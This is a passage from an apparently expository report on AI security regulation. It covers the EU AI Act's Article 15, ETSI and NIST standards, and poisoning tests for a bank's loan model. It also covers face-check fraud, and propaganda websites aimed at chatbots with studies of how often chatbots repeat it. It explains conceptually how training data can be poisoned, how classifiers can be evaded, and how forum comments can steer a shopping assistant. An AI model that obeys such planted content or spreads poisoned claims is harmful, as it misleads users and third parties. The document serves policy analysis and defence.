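Even when a system has a good purpose, security can conflict with another principle. Jobin and colleagues found that it was unclear which principles should take priority or how to resolve such conflicts. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles may conflict and asks for a judgement in each case, but it doesn't rank them.

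Publishing a model's parameters lets outside researchers look for flaws and backdoors, but it also gives attackers white-box access. Explaining individual decisions raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If a business learns that a spam filter blocked its newsletter for using the words "winner" and "free", it can appeal or rewrite the newsletter, but a spammer given the same explanation learns which words to drop. The OECD wants people to have enough information to challenge a decision that harms them, while UNESCO accepts that transparency may have to be balanced against security.

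A partial solution is to give different people different amounts of detail. A customer could learn the main reason for a refusal, and an independent auditor could examine the whole model. Security concerns also don't justify complete secrecy about how companies protect their models. Wang and colleagues agree that publishing everything could help thieves. But for each of their three questions on the subject, at least one company had published enough to score a point, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

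Publishing a new attack helps defenders prepare for it but also helps attackers copy it. The usual compromise in software is to tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix. This worked for most of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied. It works less well when the flaw is in how a model learned, since there may be no complete fix to wait for. Waiting indefinitely would leave customers unaware of a risk that attackers might discover.

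Companies can at least make it easy to report flaws in private. The White House commitments included rewards for outsiders who find flaws, but the 16 companies scored only 34.4% on this on average, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts few reports. They also cite research suggesting that unclear company policies discourage outside testing, since testers may fear legal action.

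Security and privacy often go together, as when encryption keeps patients' records from a thief. They conflict when a defender has to watch people to spot an attacker. A limit of 100 test messages a day per person works only if the operator can tell which messages come from the same person. Tracing poisoned training examples to their source requires records of who supplied them, and removing names to protect privacy may destroy those records.

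Keeping less data for less time intrudes less on users' privacy, but it also helps a patient attacker. Someone who needs 1,000 queries and sends ten a day will take 100 days. An operator who deletes the logs after a week will never see more than 70 of those queries at once. To see the whole attack, the operator would also have to keep 100 days of every honest user's messages.

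## From the principle to rules that can be checked

Two steps connect a principle such as "AI should be secure" to a test that a system can fail. Lawmakers turn the principle into a duty for particular people, and standards bodies describe how to meet that duty. The EU AI Act names data poisoning, so resistance to poisoning is a convenient requirement to trace through both steps.

Suppose a bank has built a model to score loan applicants and retrains it every month on new repayment records, some of which come from brokers. A dishonest broker could send false records in which people like the broker's own customers always repaid, so that the model learns to approve such customers. The figures in the last row of the table are invented.

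| Stage | What it requires | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system is secure | Very little |
| Duty | The bank takes appropriate measures against manipulated training data | Whether it has taken any |
| Standard | The bank checks the data again at each retraining | Whether it did so every month |
| Test | False records making up 1% of a month's data raise approvals for the broker's customers by at most two percentage points | Whether the model passes |

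Only the test shows whether the model resists the broker, and somebody still has to choose its numbers.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The duty in the second row comes from Article 15 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online guide, lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks that providers must address. The legal text calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, "where appropriate".

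The duty falls mainly on providers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duty also covers providers outside the EU. The bank built its own model, so it is the provider. If it had bought the model, the supplier would be the provider and the bank would be a deployer, which has to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies the Article to deployers as well, but a deployer can rarely change how a supplier trained a model.

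Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring borrowers. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, so it covers the bank's loan model but not its fraud detector, which criminals have more reason to attack. Spam filters and phishing detectors, the targets of many known attacks, are generally outside Article 15 too. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models from theft.

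The word "appropriate" leaves open which attacks a provider must consider, how much resistance is enough, and when the cost becomes unreasonable. The bank might plan for one dishonest broker, while a regulator might expect it to plan for five. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the Article's main terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks, but the paragraph on them names accuracy and robustness and not cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

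The Article also refers to "unauthorised third parties". That term plainly covers a stranger who breaks in to change the records. It is less clear whether it covers an employee whose job is to edit them, or a broker the bank has authorised to send them.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an analysis of the draft law by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the security requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model inside it. So the bank doesn't need a learning method that no false record can influence. It could instead use ordinary software to limit each broker to a small share of the training data.

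### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law the following July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems, which it says had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

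The Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duty begins, unless their design later changes significantly. If monthly retraining doesn't count as a change of design, a bank that launches its model in November 2027 might avoid Article 15 for years.

Standards matter because the Act itself contains no technical detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, jointly write them at the European Commission's request. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it has met the duties the standard covers unless they find evidence that it hasn't. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each harmonised standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

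The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to organise its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's harmonised status from 14 October 2026. A bank could have excellent procedures and still use a model that a broker can poison.

The standard for attacks is at an earlier stage. CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), prEN 18282, came out in May, and the German standards institute took comments on its edition until 15 July. The draft follows the wording of Article 15 closely. For data poisoning, for example, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It also has clauses on testing resistance, on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria,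 which decide whether a system passes. The clauses on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria are each less than a page long, so they can hardly contain a pass mark for every kind of system.

The draft explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. A provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft's definition of data poisoning is wider than the one used here, since it includes false documents in a database that a model searches while answering. The wider definition is convenient for defenders because the same checks on incoming documents can protect both the training data and the database.

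To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard for AI could skip the final vote if the earlier round of consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. Even if an expert pointed out that a poisoning test was too weak, the test could become an accepted way to comply until the revision. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how the Commission oversees these standards. One practical problem is access, because the German edition of the draft costs at least €149.80. A bank can easily afford that, but it is a lot for someone who only wants to know why the bank refused them a loan.

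### From British guidance to an ETSI standard

The British government started with advice in 2022, when its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published principles for the security of machine learning. These covered the supply chain for data and models and the risks of models that keep learning while in use. In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led work on international guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines organised the advice by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation.

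In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles. In April the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and public bodies from around the world, used this work for a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). By December ETSI (2025) had made the specification a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries consulted on the upgrade, and that hundreds of organisations had commented on the British documents.

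ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The difference is easy to miss and has large effects on what the standard demands about poisoning:

| Provision in EN 304 223 | Force |
|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Required |
| Cover poisoning in the threat model | Recommended |
| Check training data, and check it again when the model learns from new data | Required |
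| Document where public training data came from | Required |
| Record each page's web address and the time of collection | Recommended |
| Include every released system in a security assessment | Required |
| Use independent security testers | Recommended |
| Be able to restore a known good version | Recommended |

Most of the standard's requirements are broad, and the first is impossible to meet if "withstand" means resisting every attack. Most of the details an auditor could easily check are recommendations. An important exception is that developers must publish hashes of the model components they supply. The standard also requires companies to give a system only the permissions it needs and to have a plan for incidents.

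Another clause requires developers to tell the companies that run their systems about threats they can't resolve, and requires those companies to tell their users. If developers follow it, a business that buys an email assistant will learn about prompt injection before its first incident. But companies may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls, and a bank might be willing to tolerate a risk that falls mostly on its applicants.

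The standard is finished and free to download, but nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, lists it as valid from 31 December 2025 and not linked to any directive or regulation. ETSI promotes it as support for the AI Act's security duty. It may well help a provider prepare for that duty, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

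### The United States, Singapore and China

American guidance covers similar topics and is voluntary. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists data poisoning and adversarial examples as common security concerns, and recommends that organisations evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are. The classification by Vassilev and colleagues provides terms for such an evaluation. In December 2025 NIST published a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. None of these documents sets a minimum security score for the loan model.

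By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills to regulate the most capable models, but none had become law. A US company may still have duties under state law, the rules of its industry or its contracts. For example, if a customer writes NIST's guidance into a contract, the supplier must follow it.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. Like the ETSI standard, they cover a system from planning to the end of its life, and they advise organisations to begin with a risk assessment. ETSI has matched its requirements to both the Singapore guidelines and NIST's profile, so a company that sells in several countries can reuse much of its evidence.

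China has gone further in setting numerical requirements for training data. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, the forerunner of a national standard, in which it told providers of generative AI services to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96% of them have to be free of illegal or harmful content. Anyone can check whether a provider has done this, but the rule was written for censorship and content safety, and it would be nearly useless against a backdoor. If a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them, and an inspector who found one might see nothing illegal in it.

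### Medical devices and vehicles

Regulators of dangerous products could already keep a product off the market, and some now use that power to enforce cybersecurity requirements. Since 2023, US law has set such requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, list the software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information.

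The law doesn't mention poisoning, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Suppose a company trains a model to find tumours on scans from 20 hospitals. Under the law alone, it might concentrate on who can log in to the device. Under the guidance, it should also consider what happens if someone at one hospital mislabels scans on purpose. Guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions during the review.

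Medical devices are among the products listed in Annex I of the EU's AI Act, so those that count as high-risk come under Article 15 from August 2028. The Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well, which avoids two sets of documents for one scanner. To use this power, the Commission must decide whether a general rule about IT security is equivalent to a duty that explicitly covers data poisoning.

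Cars are outside Article 15 because the AI Act leaves them to vehicle law. The most important rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Before a manufacturer can sell a car model, it needs a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity, which is valid for up to three years. It must also assess the risks to that model, carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its protections, and report to the authorities at least once a year on the attacks it has seen.

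Regulation No. 155, written with hackers in mind, defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A criminal who changes a car's sign-recognition software over a wireless connection is clearly a cyber threat. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign never touches a component, although the car's camera reads the altered sign, so a manufacturer could leave the sticker to safety testing. That would be reasonable only if the safety tests included stickers meant to fool the camera.

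The rules for machinery are changing in the same way as those for cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that machines are leaving the AI Act's full high-risk regime and that the Commission has to write the same requirements into machinery law. Engineers will have one law to read, but protection against poisoning could be lost if the Commission doesn't copy it carefully.

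### What would count as proof

A provider that says its loan model resists poisoning needs a threat model. In the broker case, the provider might state that the attacker knows the learning method and the bank's filters, controls up to 1% of a month's records, can invent repayments but not applicants' identities, and wants approvals for one group of customers. A regulator can then dispute the 1% as too low if, for example, two brokers each supply 3% of the records.

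The next piece of evidence would come from an adaptive attack on the bank's own defences. The testers would copy the training system, add false records that the filter accepts, retrain the model and compare it with one trained on clean data. Even if the attack fails in all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

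Fifty-nine runs are practical for a loan model that trains in an hour, but no developer will train a large language model 59 times for an auditor. The evidence for large language models has to come from smaller models and from separate tests of the data filters. Since researchers still disagree about how poisoning scales with model size, an auditor should treat results from smaller models with caution.

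Testers also have to say how they combined their results. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers under several kinds of attack. A provider could publish either the average or the worst case as its robustness figure. The worst case is more relevant to a security claim, because an attacker can choose the attack. Talluri's testing software can match its results to the AI Act and to NIST's framework, which saves work, but the match shows only which requirement a test concerns, so someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

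A drill can cover the rest of Article 15. The testers plant false records without telling the staff who run the model, then measure how long the bank takes to notice, stop the retraining, remove the records and restore a clean version of the model. If the bank decides 500 applications a day and needs two weeks to notice, it will have used a poisoned model on 7,000 applications. The bank should also be able to find those applicants and reconsider their cases.

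Data records make such a clean-up possible. ETSI points out that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. The records should include the time of collection as well as the web address, because a Wikipedia article may have been false for only ten minutes. An address and a time don't prove what the page contained, though, since a website can send one text to a scraper and another to everyone else. A hash of the collected text would prove what the scraper received, if someone else has kept a copy to compare.

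Incident reports show whether the threat model was realistic. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers will have to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. A poisoning attempt that the bank catches before retraining wouldn't qualify, and one that let a few bad loans through might not either, so other banks would have no warning about the broker. The yearly reports for vehicles are better in this respect because they include attacks that the manufacturer detected, even if no one was hurt.

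### Do such rules only produce paperwork?

Critics can argue that a provider may comply without making its system secure. One item on the Fraunhofer FOKUS checklist is a yes-or-no question about whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, so a system that failed every test would still get a "yes". Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. The first harmonised standard covers management procedures. The word "appropriate" also lets a provider excuse almost any weakness with a written explanation.

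Documentation rules also take up engineers' time. If a small company has only two security engineers, the hours they spend filling in forms are hours they can't spend attacking the model, and the forms are likely to come first because they have a deadline. Large companies can hire more staff, so heavy paperwork may protect them from competitors without improving security. It is also hard to show that the documents make systems safer. The research that Talluri reviewed included no field studies of attacks on systems in use and no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

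Defenders of the rules can answer that a false record is more useful to a regulator than a vague promise. When 16 companies promised the White House that they would protect their unreleased models, outsiders couldn't tell which had done so. If the bank has to write down that it checks every broker's records before retraining, an inspector can ask for the June checks. If there are none, the bank has broken a rule. Under the AI Act, the fine for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same documents may help someone who sues after an injury.

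This reply works only for documents that could turn out to be wrong, such as a list of data sources, a threat model with numbers or a test with a pass mark set in advance. A statement that the company has a policy on poisoning doesn't qualify, because it stays true whatever happens to the model. The delay until December 2027 gives standards bodies time to ask for more documents that could be proved wrong. Meanwhile, an inspector could ask a provider for the last test its system failed and what the engineers changed afterwards, since a provider that has seriously tried to poison its own model will have an example.

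## Governments as users, targets, attackers and rule-makers

Governments write rules for AI security, but they also use AI systems, defend them and sometimes attack other people's. These roles can conflict. An intelligence agency that finds a way past a rival's face recognition has a reason to keep it secret, even if its own country's border guards use similar software.

### Who paid for the failures of face checks

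During the Covid-19 pandemic, criminals claimed US unemployment benefits in other people's names, and many states hired companies such as ID.me to check applicants' identities. Typically, the applicant uploads a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and software compares the two faces. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else.

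That figure counts the attempts ID.me noticed, so it is weak evidence of how many succeeded. It also comes from a company that sells protection against fraud. In 2021 ID.me's chief executive put the losses from fraudulent unemployment claims at more than $400 billion, nearly ten times the potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general later identified. The company couldn't show how it reached this number, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022).

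The New Jersey man who wore wigs did succeed in stealing money. The $2.5 million in his case was an early estimate of what he had tried to steal. By his sentencing in 2023, he had been tied to at least 180 false claims for over $7.5 million, and California and the federal government had lost at least $3.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. He had collected his victims' names and Social Security numbers from the dark web, so they were harmed without ever having used ID.me.

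InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* quotes a federal agent who found that the claimant looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the victim's age or sex. If his fake licences carried his own photo, a more robust face comparison would not have stopped him. Comparing each new selfie with all the earlier ones might have caught him, but that requires storing everyone's face, and the number of false matches grows with the collection. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, each applicant will match about ten strangers in a collection of ten million. ID.me's investigators eventually identified the man and reported him.

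The identity checks also delayed honest applicants. ID.me told Congress that 10% to 15% of users failed the automated check and had to prove their identity in a video call. In April 2021, the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of 21 states, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. In New Jersey, where a second company let people verify their identity in person, the average was six minutes.

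Most of the people who failed the check were probably not impostors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants are impostors, and the check stops 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would stop 900 impostors and send 9,900 honest people to the video queue. Nobody seems to have counted how many applicants gave up or never got their money.

Face recognition error rates differ between demographic groups. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023) cites NIST tests in which programs failed to match two photos of the same person at rates ranging from under 0.5% to over 10%, often with higher rates for women and younger people. NIST later traced much of the difference between groups to poor photographs, including underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. The programs also wrongly matched photos of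 two different people more often for women and for Asian and African American faces, so an impostor may find it easier to pass as someone from those groups.

Still, 22 of the 24 state agencies that used such contractors told the Office of Inspector General that they had reduced improper payments. Oregon paused its automated check to look for unequal effects and found that some groups completed it less often than others, though the study couldn't establish why.

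Newer cases suggest that identity documents are still an easy target. *Creator of 'OnlyFake' Pleads Guilty in $1.2 Million Digital ID Fraud Scheme* (Truță, 2026), published in March, reports on a website that sold more than 10,000 counterfeit digital documents, including driver's licences for all 50 states. Buyers could choose whether a document looked like a scan or a photograph. The pandemic losses also remain unsettled. In June, the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026) was still urging a financial institution to freeze money on prepaid cards linked to fraudulent claims.

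### Borders, weapons and power grids

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, was an early warning to policymakers about attacks on more dangerous systems. It named five exposed areas: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI is taking over, and civil society. In its opening scenario, a terrorist puts $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs, causing self-driving cars to misclassify them as green lights, and a city's traffic collapses.

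Someone using another person's passport at an automated border gate has to make the software recognise them as that person, which is a targeted attack. Someone avoiding a watchlist only needs the software to fail to recognise them. Patterned glasses have achieved both in experiments. An officer can tell a traveller to take the glasses off, but this is harder to enforce when people photograph themselves at home. A backdoor in the model would be worse, because the same trigger would work at every gate that used it.

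An army might use a classifier to find tanks in drone pictures. The enemy could paint its tanks to hide them or build decoys to attract missiles. Civilians could die if the classifier mistook a bus for a troop carrier. Since the enemy can rarely query the classifier, it would have to test its tricks on a substitute model or on software copied from a captured drone. It could also poison the classifier without access to the army's computers, because the army has to train it on pictures of the enemy's tanks. If every tank in those pictures is under the same kind of net, the classifier may learn to treat the net as a sign of a tank. The enemy could then put the nets on old trucks so that the classifier labels them as tanks.

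A power company might use a model to flag unusual sensor readings. An attacker who controls a few sensors could slowly shift what the model treats as normal, as in the example of the averaging detector, and then damage equipment without setting off an alarm. Evading the model without poisoning it is harder, because the voltage, current and power readings have to stay consistent with one another. Simple devices such as circuit breakers, which trip at a set current whatever the model's output, limit the damage from both attacks.

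| Area | Shown in experiments | Related case outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Border control | Glasses that fool face recognition | Wigs, masks and fake licences in benefit claims |
| Military recognition | Stickers that make a classifier misread road signs | Inflatable tanks in 1944, which fooled German analysts |
| Infrastructure | Poisoned requests that weaken a firewall | Emails sent to poison Gmail's spam filter |

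The last column includes no attacks on a border gate's software, a weapon's classifier or a power grid. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because armies seldom publish their failures and an operator may mistake an attack for a malfunction.

Some of Comiter's expectations have held up well. He wrote that these weaknesses come from how models learn and that nobody could fix them like ordinary bugs, which is still true of small perturbations and prompt injection. He was also right about content filters, which spammers and phishers do evade.

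Comiter's traffic scenario has held up less well. In the experiment he cites, stickers made a classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, not green lights. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide signs from commercial vehicles, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. A terrorist could also remove the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. Comiter also wrote three years before ChatGPT, and much of the recent evidence about attacks by states concerns text that chatbots read.

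### Websites written for chatbots

In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, drew attention to the Pravda network, a group of about 150 web domains that had published some 3.6 million articles promoting the Kremlin's views. NewsGuard argued that the network was trying to influence chatbots. One of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because propaganda that people ignore also has a small audience.

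In another campaign, the intention to influence chatbots' answers is on record. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a $46.5 million contract between the Israeli government and the firm of Brad Parscale, an American political consultant. Parscale promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". He confirmed this aim to the Washington Examiner in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*, and pointed out that his public filings disclose the work. Most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month. The contract is good evidence that a government will pay to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that the websites changed any chatbot's answers.

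Such text can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search, and only the first is poisoning. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it in a search, so counts of such links are weak evidence of what its training data contained.

### Does it work?

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

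Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past chatbots' safeguards. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, almost always when the question concerned a detail that the mainstream press hadn't covered. They blame "data voids", topics on which reliable text is scarce. They argue that if the network had changed the models more generally, links to it should have appeared for all kinds of questions. But repeated answers to 13 questions are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be.

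A far larger study supports their low figure. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test in which a program wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, and put them to five models. The models gave nearly 90,000 answers. They agreed with the propaganda in fewer than 10% of their answers to questions about it, and in an even smaller share of their answers to ordinary questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did well on 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, although some search engines' AI summaries need more caution. NewsGuard's researchers helped write those questions, so the better result is probably not due to a more lenient tester.

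Other tests from the same period are more worrying. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found content attributed to the Russian state in 18% of responses to 300 queries. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for malicious ones.

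The highest figures come from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the chatbot adds a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

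| Study | What the questions were about | Answers that supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, most of them obscure | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 20% and 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Under 10% |

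The studies used different models and different definitions of support, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a chatbot supports a false claim in 30% of its answers on topics where reliable text is scarce and in 3% of its other answers. If 2% of users' questions are on those topics, the overall rate is about 3.5%. If half of them are, the rate is 16.5%. The companies could show which figure is closer to the real rate by publishing aggregate data on what people ask, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

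A scarcity of text on a topic therefore explains where chatbots fail better than the number of Pravda articles does. The publishers can still be at fault, because a state can create that scarcity by inventing an event. Russian state media reported that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, and other newspapers had no reason to report that nothing had happened there. In the Global Disinformation Index test, Mistral answered that Russia had taken the village. When asked the same question eight times, it sometimes denied the claim, sometimes repeated it with or without a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact.

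Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. Excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches cut the number of answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers as before agreed with the propaganda, perhaps because other sites had copied it.

### State media in the training data

States can also influence models through training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

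The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that the language alone did not cause the whole change.

Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated parts of the study on current models. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they had memorised more state media phrases than the older models.

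Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. A censor writes for newspaper readers, and the text later ends up in a model's training data, so it isn't poisoning. However, the share is 16 times the 0.1% that researchers once assumed a poisoning attack needed. A government that already controls its newspapers could use this route deliberately with little extra effort.

### Governments as buyers

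A government can demand more from a supplier than most customers can, but it doesn't always do so. The Office of Inspector General reported that, of the 24 state agencies that used face recognition contractors, 15 had contracts with no requirements for storing applicants' data and 10 had contracts with no standard for the face check. The federal government had given the states little guidance on the technology. Applicants who needed the money couldn't easily refuse to hand over their pictures, and they can't change their faces if those pictures leak.

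The 24 agencies together used only ten contractors, and ID.me alone had contracts with at least 25 state agencies of various kinds. A disguise that fools one company's software may therefore work in many states. Using several suppliers limits the damage, but each supplier's software needs testing, and attacks can transfer between models trained on similar data.

The same problem arises with chatbots. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, refers to the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with a handful of AI companies. It notes that good newspapers often charge readers or block the programs that collect text for AI, while Russian and Chinese state media is free. It recommends that federal purchasing rules require suppliers to disclose which sources their models cite. That would help, but the Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes used web pages without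 linking to them, so counting links would miss some of the sources' influence. Comiter proposed a broader condition in 2019, that companies prove they follow good security practices before selling AI to the government.

Most countries have no leading AI developer and have to depend on a foreign one. The provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it. A government can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, but someone may have planted a backdoor in it before publication. Political slant is easier to test for than a backdoor. Messing compared nine current models and found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Buying an American model reduces this slant but does not remove it, since American models also favour China more when people ask in Chinese.

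### Disclosing a weakness or keeping it

For decades, governments that find flaws in ordinary software have had to choose between reporting them and keeping them for their own use. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret until someone stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and published it in 2017. Attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

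The case for disclosure is weaker in machine learning because there may be no complete fix to release. If an agency found a pattern that hid vehicles from a rival's drones, publishing it would let other armies copy it at once. Developers might take months to make their classifiers resist the pattern, and the classifiers would probably still be vulnerable to slightly different ones. The agency would also have a reason to use the pattern soon, because the rival might retrain its model.

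An attack on one model can also work on another, which weakens the case for secrecy. If the rival trained its classifier on pictures similar to those used by the agency's own army, the pattern may hide vehicles from both. The agency can check this privately before it decides, and if its army is vulnerable, it can warn the army's supplier without publishing anything. But if that supplier also sells to the rival, an update that protects the army may protect the rival too. The agency would then have to leave its own army exposed to keep the attack usable.

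## Consumers and the groups that speak for them

An intelligence agency that knows of an attack can test its own systems against it, but consumers can't do this with the assistants they use. Some of the people harmed by an attack have never used an assistant. An affected party is anyone harmed by an attack, whether or not they were its target or used the system.

### Four ways to be affected

Suppose a company that sells a worthless sleep supplement posts comments about it on a forum, hoping that AI shopping assistants will read them. Ana asks her assistant to buy something to help her father sleep, and it orders the supplement. Ana is both the user and a target, someone the attacker sets out to exploit or damage, because the company wants her money. The assistant also judged an honest supplement maker and ranked it lower, much as a bank's model judges a loan applicant. Ana's father, who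 takes the pills, is a bystander, and so are the moderators who have to find and delete the comments.

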